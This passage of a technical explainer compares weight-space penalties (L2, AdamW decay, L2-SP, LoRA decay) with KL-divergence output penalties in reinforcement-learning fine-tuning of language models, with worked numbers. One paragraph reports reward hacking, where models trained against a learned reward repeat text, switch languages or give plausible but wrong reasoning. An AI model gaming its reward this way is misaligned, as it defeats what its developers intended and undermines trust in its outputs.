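# Penalising weights versus penalising outputs in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

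## How policy-gradient fine-tuning works and where a penalty enters

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers take a network that already produces fluent text, have it answer a set of prompts, score the answers, and adjust the network so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Over thousands of rounds this can change the model a great deal, sometimes in ways nobody wanted. To limit this, many developers subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty can apply to the network's weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside it (often billions of them), or to its outputs, which are the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text. Both kinds of penalty are called regularisation, but they are not fully interchangeable.

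### From weights to probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the network computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $z_i$ and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

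With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits affect them.

Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, is a standard measure of how spread out such a distribution is, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The toy distribution has an entropy of about 0.83, against a maximum of 1.10 when all three tokens are equally likely. If the logits were 10, 0 and 0, the first token would be almost certain and the entropy would be about 0.001.

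To write a whole response, the system draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. The probability of a response is therefore a product of next-token probabilities. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $x$ for the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the response, then

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

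The notation $y_{<t}$ means all the tokens before position $t$. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy here. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the formulas below use log-probabilities.

### One training step

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is older and simpler than reinforcement learning. Developers collect example responses and change the weights to raise the log-probability of every token in them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the responses, and training makes each one more or less likely depending on its score.

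The score, or reward, can come from a second neural network trained to predict human preferences or from a program that checks the answer. Using a program is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used RLVR to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Maths answers had to appear in a set format so that a rule could compare them with the known solutions, and code had to pass test cases. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 sampled responses to each. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

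The aim is to maximise the average reward $R(x,y)$ over responses drawn from the policy. The difficulty is that the reward is just a number attached to a finished text, and nobody can differentiate a test suite with respect to the weights. The way round this, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, is to differentiate the probabilities instead. For one prompt the average reward is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) R(x,y)$. Only $\pi_\theta$ depends on the weights, and the chain rule gives $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. So the gradient is itself an average over sampled responses, which a computer can estimate by sampling some. This is the REINFORCE gradient:

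$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

The derivation gives $R$ where the formula has $A$, the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline. Because probabilities always sum to one, subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the average gradient unchanged, but it does change the noise in the gradient estimate. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, wrong answers contribute nothing, so the update depends only on which right answers were sampled. With a baseline, an answer that scores above it has a positive advantage and becomes more likely, and one that scores below it becomes less likely.

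*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm described next, writes the SFT gradient as the same sum of log-probability gradients, but over a fixed set of responses and with a coefficient of 1 in place of the advantage.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) gets its baseline by comparison. It samples several responses to one prompt and computes, for response $i$ with reward $r_i$,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

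Suppose a model generates eight responses to a maths problem. Two are right and earn a reward of 1, and six are wrong and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$ if we divide by the group size, as *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) does. Each right response gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. The eight advantages sum to zero.

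GRPO then applies a response's advantage equally to all of its tokens, as *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains. If a response takes a clumsy detour but reaches the right answer, training reinforces the detour along with the rest. The computer adds up the resulting gradients and moves the weights a small distance in the direction of their sum.

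Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation favours prompts on which the responses are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, and that some variants drop the division for this reason. A right answer has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one out of eight, but only 1 if four are right. When all eight are right, or all eight wrong, the standard deviation is zero. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the learning signal then vanishes or explodes. Implementations commonly add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the signal vanish because every numerator is also zero.

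### Why anyone adds a penalty

The REINFORCE gradient doesn't refer to the model that training started from, so if an odd change to the weights raises the reward, the update makes it. This is a problem because the reward usually doesn't capture everything the developers wanted. Lambert describes models optimised too hard against a learned reward that repeat text, switch languages, or give easy-to-follow mathematical reasoning with wildly wrong answers. Exploiting the gap between the reward and the developers' intention is called reward hacking. The DeepSeek team didn't use neural reward models in its reasoning training because it had observed that they were susceptible to reward hacking. It did need preference-based rewards for the general-purpose model R1, but used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking.

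Developers also worry that fine-tuning will erode abilities a model already has. All prompts share the same weights, so an update computed on maths problems can change the answers to questions about history. *PanoEnv* (2026), which applies GRPO to spatial reasoning about panoramic scenes, says it penalises outputs to prevent catastrophic forgetting, though this is a stated aim and not a measured result. Some evidence supports the worry. Lambert recounts that OpenAI mixed ordinary pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning to repair regressions on public language benchmarks. Other evidence suggests the worry can be overdone. Lambert also recounts that Tülu 3, an openly documented model, went through reinforcement learning on maths prompts alone and kept its abilities across a broad set of tasks.

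Fine-tuning can also narrow the model's distribution, because reinforcing responses that already succeed concentrates probability on them and lowers the entropy. *DeepSeekMath* found a trace of this. Reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several samples, but not the chance that at least one of them was right. The paper interprets this as a sharper distribution over answers the model could already produce. Extreme narrowing also stops GRPO from working, because eight copies of one response earn equal rewards and every advantage is zero. An old remedy is an entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards spread-out distributions.

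Finally, training can collapse. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. GRPO limits policy changes by clipping. When developers make several updates from one batch of samples, a token stops contributing once its probability has moved far enough in the desired direction from its value at sampling time. With two updates per batch, training was stable with clipping and unstable without it. With a single update per batch, clipping has no effect because the probabilities have not yet moved when the update happens. Those runs improved for a while and then collapsed, with the policy drifting far from its starting point. A small penalty on the outputs did not prevent the collapse, although a sufficiently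 strong one did in a related set-up without clipping.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the recent version that produced the samples. The penalties discussed in this report measure deviation from a reference that stays fixed for longer, either a saved copy of the model or zero.

Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists recent recipes that leave out the penalty against a saved copy of the model, including those for GLM-5 and for the Kimi models from K2 to K3. He and his colleagues tested the penalty for TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and they left it out of the final recipe.

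### Two spaces and two objectives

A phone plays music through a speaker, and each has its own volume control. With the phone at 0.5 and the speaker at 0.8, the loudness is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. With the phone at 1.0 and the speaker at 0.4, it is again 0.4. Someone listening from the next room couldn't tell the two settings apart, though someone looking at the dials could.

The dials correspond to weight space, the space of all parameter settings, where the distance between two models is the distance between their lists of parameter values. The sound corresponds to function space, the space of input-to-output mappings, where two models are close if they give similar outputs for the same inputs. A network's weights determine its function, but many settings of the weights can give the same function.

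Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, tracked both distances as they trained a small image classifier from three random starting points. In weight space, the three networks began far apart and moved further apart. Yet all three fitted the training images perfectly and scored about 50% on new ones, and in function space they followed nearly the same path until late in training. These were image classifiers, not language models, and their functions did eventually diverge, but the result supports the paper's general caution that a penalty on parameters, such as weight decay, is useful to the extent that distance in weight space approximates distance in function space.

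For a language model the usual yardstick in function space is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same options it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

that is, the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over samples from $P$. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. If the original model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence of the second from the first is $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2 \approx 0.37$. (Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives a different number, so direction matters.)

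The two penalised objectives, both to be maximised, are then

$$\begin{aligned}
J_{\text{weights}}(\theta) &= \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \lambda \sum_i \theta_i^2 \\
J_{\text{outputs}}(\theta) &= \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right]
\end{aligned}$$

$\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each penalty, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model that fine-tuning started from. The sum of squares in the upper line is the simplest L2 penalty. A variant squares each weight's difference from its starting value, and the widely used optimiser AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate operation.

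The lower objective is the familiar one in language-model work. *DeepSeekMath* used it with $\beta = 0.04$. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty constrained the policy very loosely. The upper objective has been used outside language modelling. In *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) added an L2 penalty on the policy network's weights while training simulated robots to walk and run. Of the six regularisers they compared, it most often improved the reward. Such robot policies start from random weights, so pulling the weights towards zero puts no earlier learning at risk. The same pull could damage what a language model learned in pretraining, which is stored in its starting weights.

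The formulas alone imply several differences. The L2 penalty needs no prompts, because its gradient for each weight is $2\lambda\theta_i$ regardless of the prompt or the output. The KL penalty measures changes in behaviour only on the prompts that developers supply. At the first step of fine-tuning, when the model and the reference are identical, the KL penalty and its gradient are zero, but the L2 penalty already pulls the weights toward zero. In the phone-and-speaker case, the sum of squares is 0.89 for one pair of settings and 1.16 for the other, while any penalty on the sound would be the same for both.

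Training changes only the weights, so both penalties act through them, and both reduce the reward somewhat. The formulas don't show how far limiting the size of the weights also limits changes in the output probabilities, or whether limiting changes in the probabilities helps keep the weights from changing.

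## Penalties on the weights: L2, weight decay and distance from the starting point

A weight penalty acts like a spring on each parameter of the network, pulling it towards a fixed value. It matters a great deal whether that value is zero or the one the parameter had when fine-tuning began.

One weight is enough to compare the options. Suppose that pretraining left it at 0.5 and that reinforcement learning has since moved it to 0.52. Let the learning rate $\eta$, which scales every update, be 0.001, and let the penalty strength $\lambda$ be 0.1. (Reinforcement-learning runs normally use far lower learning rates, but these values keep the numbers readable.)

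### A pull towards zero

Optimisers conventionally minimise a loss, so let $L(\theta)$ be minus the average reward. The L2 penalty adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \theta_i^2$ to it, where the half is there only to cancel the 2 that appears on differentiating. The penalty's gradient for each weight is then $\lambda\theta_i$, and a step of plain gradient descent is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\big(\nabla L(\theta_t) + \lambda\theta_t\big) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

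The method is called "weight decay" because, as the form on the right shows, each step multiplies the weight by a number slightly below one. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, take this rule from Hanson and Pratt (1988) and prove that, under plain gradient descent, it produces the same steps as an L2 penalty of matching strength. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trace the penalty further back, to Tikhonov's 1943 work on equations whose solutions are unstable.

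The term $\lambda\theta_i$ does not depend on the prompt, the tokens or the reward, so weight decay still applies when all responses in a GRPO group get the same score and the reward gradient is zero.

In the example, each step of decay shrinks the weight by 0.0001 of its value. At 0.52, that is a decrease of 52 millionths, which happens to move the weight back towards its pretrained value of 0.5. If nothing else changed the weight, it would pass 0.5 after about 390 steps and keep shrinking. At the first step of fine-tuning, when the weight is still at 0.5, decay moves it 50 millionths away from the pretrained value. If fine-tuning had lowered the weight to 0.48, decay would move it even further away.

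Under weight decay, a weight keeps its value only if the loss gradient fully offsets the decay. During pretraining, the broad mix of text provides that gradient for the weights the model needs. Fine-tuning data is narrower, so a batch of maths problems may provide none for a weight that matters for history questions.

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found a similar effect in an image-reconstruction network fine-tuned in stages, each on only part of the image. Adding an L2 penalty at every stage increased forgetting, and at strengths of $10^{-4}$ and above the network failed to learn the new material at any learning rate tried. According to the paper, the penalty probably increased forgetting because the easiest way to shrink the weights was to degrade the part of the image that the current stage left out. The best setting found with the penalty at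 every stage had a strength of $10^{-7}$ and made no significant difference to forgetting. An image network is very different from a language model, but the argument about unsupported weights doesn't depend on images.

### What AdamW changes

Developers rarely train language models with plain gradient descent, and *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) describes AdamW as the standard reference optimiser. AdamW modifies Adam, an optimiser that gives every weight its own step size. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $\hat m$ of recent gradients $g$ and a running average $\hat v$ of their squares. It divides $\hat m$ by the square root of $\hat v$, so a weight whose gradients are always large doesn't take correspondingly large steps.

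There are two places to put the penalty. Adam with an L2 term uses

$$g_t = \nabla L(\theta_t) + \lambda\theta_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

while AdamW uses

$$g_t = \nabla L(\theta_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the L2 version, $\lambda\theta_t$ enters both running averages, and Adam divides it by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ along with the loss gradient. AdamW's weight decay is called "decoupled" because it stays out of the averages and shrinks the weight directly.

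Suppose two weights both equal 0.52, but one has had gradients around 0.5 in size and the other around 5. The L2 term adds 0.052 to the gradient of each. After Adam divides by the size of past gradients, this term moves the first weight by about 100 millionths per step and the second by only about 10 millionths. AdamW's weight decay moves both by 52 millionths.

Loshchilov and Hutter prove that no L2 strength can reproduce decoupled decay when the optimiser scales different weights differently. If those scales were fixed, decoupled decay would be equivalent to an L2 penalty that multiplies each squared weight by a factor proportional to that weight's typical gradient size. Adam's scales change at every step, so this equivalence is only a guide to intuition. Strictly speaking, a developer who trains with AdamW is therefore not optimising "reward minus $\lambda$ times the sum of squares".

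They made the change to improve accuracy on unseen images. In image classifiers they trained from scratch, decoupled decay gave a 15% relative improvement in test error over L2 inside Adam. Those networks had no pretrained abilities to protect, so we can't conclude from this result whether AdamW's decay is good for fine-tuning. Their original rule kept the decay separate from the base learning rate. The version above, which *Navigating LLM Valley* gives as AdamW's update, multiplies the two, so a low learning rate makes the decay weak.

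Two recent variants of weight decay still pull the weights towards zero. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) makes the decay coefficient proportional to the learning rate and reports more stable weight and gradient norms. *Cautious Weight Decay* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies decay only to weights that the optimiser is already moving towards zero, and improves the final loss in language-model pretraining. This second variant never opposes the loss, so it would be an odd choice for restraining a model against its reward.

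Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, describe an accident that shows decay acting alone on a large language model. Gnani.AI had added 32,000 tokens for Indian languages to a model of about 30 billion parameters. Each token has its own row in the input embedding matrix and in the matrix that produces the logits. To train only the new rows, the developers set the gradients of the old ones to zero. But AdamW still multiplied the old rows by a number below one at each step, and they changed by about 4% over 8,000 steps. In this run, the model's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 71.5% just after the new rows were added to 34%, which is close to guessing.

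The developers attribute the drop to the drift, but the new rows were training at the same time, so decay may not account for all of it. Their fix was to copy the old rows before each step and restore them afterwards. This was continued pretraining, not reinforcement learning, but AdamW would decay a weight with no reward gradient in the same way.

### A pull towards the starting weights

The obvious repair is to move the anchor. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, argued that the pretrained values are a more sensible reference point than zero. They proposed L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point":

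$$\Omega(\theta) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^0)^2$$

with $\theta^0$ the pretrained weights. The gradient is $\lambda(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)$. At the first step of fine-tuning this is exactly zero, and afterwards it grows with the distance travelled. In the example it moves the weight back by 2 millionths per step, against 52 for decay towards zero. The gap becomes stark if the reward gradient disappears and the penalties act alone. After 10,000 steps, decay towards zero would bring the weight down to 0.19, while the pull towards the start would leave it at about 0.507.

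Li and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers to recognise general objects, indoor scenes and dog breeds. Every penalty they tried that pulled the weights towards their pretrained values did better than ordinary weight decay. When a new task needed a new final layer, that layer had no pretrained values, so they decayed its weights towards zero.

Later work on images was less favourable to L2-SP. *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (2020) extended the comparison to birds, cars, aircraft and flowers, and found ordinary L2 very competitive with L2-SP. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) found L2-SP worse than L2 on datasets chosen for being unlike the pretraining data. Its best results in most settings came from combining the two penalties, with ordinary L2 on the upper layers so that they could specialise. L2-SP would be expected to do worse when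 the new task needs weights far from the pretrained ones, because it penalises that distance.

All three comparisons, however, scored the network on the new task. Someone who uses a penalty to preserve old abilities may accept a somewhat worse score there. Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, seek a compromise by penalising some layers strongly and letting the rest change freely, depending on how consistently each layer's updates reduce the loss.

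The most direct comparison in language-like data comes from Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small transformers, of 12.6 million parameters, on strings from an artificial grammar in which six rules could expand each symbol, then fine-tuned them on strings that used only three of the six. They measured how often the models still used the deleted rules in their output, and whether a simple classifier reading the models' internal activations could still tell which symbol a deleted rule stood for. High classifier accuracy means that a model can still recognise the deleted rules in text, even if it no longer uses them when writing.

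With no penalty at all, the deleted rules vanished from the output quickly, but the internal knowledge lasted for orders of magnitude longer. It eventually eroded as random noise in the updates accumulated and carried the weights away from where they started. The team then added one of two rules, both applied separately from the Adam step as in AdamW:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta \qquad\text{or}\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\lambda\,(\theta^0-\theta)$$

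Acting alone, either rule brings the weights close to its target in about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, or 10,000 in the running example. Decay towards zero destroyed the internal knowledge sooner than training with no penalty, and much sooner whenever $1/(\eta\lambda)$ was shorter than the time the noise would have needed to destroy it. A strong enough pull towards the pretrained weights kept the classifier's accuracy near 100% for the whole run, while a weak one only delayed the drop in accuracy.

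Neither penalty changed how fast the model stopped writing the deleted rules. It stopped well before $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, and the change required only a small movement of the weights, which the fine-tuning gradient could sustain against even the strongest pull. Pulling the weights toward their starting values therefore protected the model's internals but did almost nothing to keep its outputs from changing. These were small models under supervised fine-tuning, and some runs lasted ten million steps, so the timescales won't transfer directly to a reinforcement-learning run of a few thousand steps.

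### Decay on low-rank adapters

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained weights untouched and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$ the model uses

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $W_0$ is 1,000 by 1,000 and the inner dimension, or rank, is 8, the correction takes 16,000 trainable numbers in place of a million. Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails Loudly*, describe the standard initialisation: one factor is random and the other is zero, so the product is zero and training starts from the original model.

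With LoRA, ordinary weight decay pulls the model towards its starting point, whereas in full fine-tuning the same setting in the same optimiser pulls it towards zero. *On the Duality between Gradient Transformations and Adapters* (2025) points out that software libraries apply decay only to trainable parameters. Decay therefore shrinks $A$ and $B$ but leaves $W_0$ unchanged. As $A$ and $B$ shrink, so does the correction they add to $W_0$, and the model moves back towards its pretrained state.

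If the running example's weight is written as $0.5 + b \cdot a$, with $a$ starting at 0.2 and $b$ at 0, and training raises $b$ to 0.1, the weight becomes $0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.52$. One step of decay multiplies each factor by 0.9999, so the correction falls by 4 millionths, from 0.02 to 0.019996. This is twice the reduction under L2-SP, because both factors shrink and their product is multiplied by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$.

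Cesista, Simal and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Muon*, remove the doubling by multiplying each factor by $\sqrt{1-\eta\lambda}$ instead, so that settings carry over between LoRA and full training. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) adopts the same rule.

The movements per step, in millionths, compare as follows for a weight that started at 0.5:

| Penalty | Pulls towards | Weight still at 0.50 | Weight now at 0.52 |
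|---|---|---|---|
| L2, plain gradient descent | 0 | 50 | 52 |
| L2 inside Adam | 0 | about 10 to 100, depending on past gradients | about 10 to 100, depending on past gradients |
| Decay in AdamW | 0 | 50 | 52 |
| L2-SP | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Decay on both LoRA factors | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |

Decay on LoRA factors isn't quite equivalent to L2-SP, because the penalty also depends on how the change in the weights is split between the factors. *GPart* (2026) notes that half the sum of squares of the factors is only an upper bound on the size of the change. In the example, that half-sum is $(0.2^2+0.1^2)/2 = 0.025$, while the actual change is 0.02. Factors of 0.4 and 0.05 would give the same model, but the half-sum would be about 0.081.

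The penalty also tends to lower the rank of the correction, which is the number of independent directions in which it acts. Kim and colleagues explain that minimising a loss with an L2 penalty on both factors is equivalent to minimising it with a penalty on the correction's nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in each of these directions. Penalising it tends to leave a few strong directions and remove the rest. On SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the best full fine-tuning solution had a rank of up to 749 without the penalty, 5 at a penalty strength of 0.005, and 1 at 0.1.

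The equivalence holds for L2 and plain gradient descent, and the argument about Adam applies here too. Still, *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) reports the same tendency in GPT-2, an early language model, fine-tuned with LoRA. More decay lowered the ratio of the correction's nuclear norm to its root-sum-of-squares norm, which indicates that the correction was concentrated in fewer directions.

At the start of training, while $b$ is still zero, decay shrinks $a$. This doesn't change the model's output, but it slows later learning because the gradient for $b$ is proportional to $a$. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026) uses a penalty without this drawback to limit forgetting in a LoRA-trained search model that finds skills for AI agents. The penalty pulls each factor towards its own initial value, so it leaves $a$ at 0.2 and shrinks only $b$. At equal strength, this penalty and L2-SP both move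 the example weight back by 2 millionths.

### The case for penalising weights

The practical argument for penalising weights is that it takes less computation. A KL penalty needs the reference model's probability for every token of every sampled response, which means running a second network alongside the one in training. Decay towards zero takes one multiplication per weight. L2-SP needs a stored copy of the starting weights, which a LoRA model already includes, but doesn't need to run it.

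Another argument for a weight penalty is that it acts on all the parameters, including those that serve abilities the training prompts never touch, while a KL penalty covers only the supplied prompts. If a pull towards the start returned every weight to its original value, the model would behave exactly as before on every input, which no finite set of prompts can guarantee. The results of Luo and colleagues give this argument some empirical support, since their strongest pull towards the starting weights preserved knowledge that had long since stopped showing in the outputs.

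But the guarantee is exact only at zero distance, where the model has learned nothing. At any other distance, L2-SP penalises a change of 0.02 in a weight equally whether that weight affects nearly every output or none. Li and colleagues also tested a version that penalises movement more in weights to which the outputs are more sensitive. They also mention that an earlier team working on lifelong learning had tried preserving a network's parameters instead of its outputs, without interesting results.

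There is little evidence from reinforcement learning itself. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) simulated a four-parameter policy that could answer a question or abstain, and that lost reward for wrong answers. Such a policy can collapse into never answering. Replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on distance in weight space prevented the collapse in two of three settings, where the policy answered 23% and 47% of questions, close to the ideal rates of 26% and 47%. In the third setting, the ideal rate was 3.5% and the policy answered no questions. Distance in weight space is far less likely to be misleading with four parameters than with billions.

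## Penalties on the outputs: KL divergence from a reference policy

During training with a KL penalty, the training code samples a response from the policy and then runs the same tokens through the reference policy. This gives two log-probabilities for every token, and their difference measures how much more likely the token is under the policy than under the reference.

Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of a short response probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, while the reference gives them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The log-probabilities differ by 0.41, 0 and 2.08, or about 2.5 in total. With $\beta = 0.04$ the penalty is 0.1, so a reward of 1 becomes 0.9. The total for a single response can be negative if its tokens have become less likely, but the average over the policy's responses can't be. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward usually arrives at the end of the response,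 while the penalty applies token by token. In this example, nearly all of the penalty falls on the third token, where the probabilities differ most.

The KL penalty comes from control theory. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) credits Jaques and colleagues with bringing it to sequence models in 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues with applying it in 2019 to language models trained on human preferences. According to Lambert, Ziegler's team chose a target divergence and used a controller to raise $\beta$ by up to 2% per step when the policy was too far from the reference and lower it when the policy was too close. Most developers who use the penalty now keep $\beta$ constant.

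### The distribution the penalty aims at

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums merge into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one, so divide it by its total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and call the result $\pi^*$:

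$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Its probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by the exponential of reward over $\beta$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

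Take a prompt with three possible responses. A is wrong, B is right, and C is right but uses an unusual method.

| Response | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.462 | 0.240 | 0.0001 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.448 | 0.633 | 0.833 |
| C | 1 | 0.05 | 0.090 | 0.127 | 0.167 |

With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy still gives the wrong answer 46% of the time. A policy that always answered B would get the full reward of 1, but its divergence from the reference would be $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, so its net score would be −0.39, compared with 0.42 for the optimal policy.

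B stays five times as likely as C in every column because they earn the same reward. To draw level with B, C would need an extra reward of $\beta \log 5$, which is 1.61 when $\beta = 1$ but only 0.16 when $\beta = 0.1$. In general, a response that is $k$ times rarer under the reference catches up if its reward is higher by $\beta \log k$. At $\beta = 0.001$, the value in *DeepSeek-R1*, a response a million times rarer would need only 0.014 more. (GRPO rescales the rewards and applies the penalty differently, so this is only a rough guide to what happened there.)

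In 2022, Korbak and colleagues proposed reading this formula as Bayesian inference. The reference is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of a right answer are 0.30 to 0.70. With $\beta = 0.5$, the likelihood ratio in favour of right answers is $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so the posterior odds are about 3.2 to 1, or a probability of 76%. Training is then variational inference, meaning a search for the weights whose distribution is closest to the posterior.

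On this reading, the penalty helps define the goal rather than merely slowing progress towards the highest reward. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) shows that, with rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to correct responses as $\beta$ approaches zero. In the example, this limit gives B a probability of 0.833 and C a probability of 0.167. When $\beta$ is exactly zero, every policy that answers only B or C scores 1, so the objective no longer determines which one training produces. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise recommends treating the penalised objective mainly as matching a target distribution.

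The reference policy also limits what training can find. If it gives a response zero probability, so does the optimal policy, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, but the probability of a long response can be extremely small. *SAGE* (2026) argues that training therefore cannot, in practice, reach lines of reasoning that the reference policy rarely samples. The optimal policy might give such a response a high probability, but no update can reinforce it if it is never sampled.

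### Reverse and forward KL

The penalty above is the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's samples. The forward KL averages over the reference's samples, and the two differ greatly when the policy stops producing outputs that the reference produces.

Suppose the reference splits its probability evenly between two valid methods of solving a problem, and the policy uses one of them 99.9% of the time. The reverse KL is then about 0.69 and the forward KL about 2.76. If the probability of the other method falls to one in a million, the reverse KL hardly changes, because it can't exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ here. The forward KL rises to 6.2 and has no upper limit.

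*ARMOR* (2026) attributes some failures of the penalty in long training runs to this property. A policy can collapse onto a narrow set of shortcuts with little penalty, provided the reference already gave those shortcuts a reasonable probability. In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that dropped C and always answered B would score only 0.018 below the optimum, a difference that noise in the updates could easily exceed.

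Still, reverse KL does not inevitably reduce a policy to one kind of response, because the exact optimum keeps both right answers. Shah and colleagues cite GX-Chen and colleagues, who found that coverage depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on how the rewards compare with the reference probabilities, and less on the direction of the divergence.

### A fixed reference and a limit on each step

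Reinforcement learning also uses KL divergence for another purpose, which is to stop any single update from going too far. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, maximises the expected advantage under a constraint:

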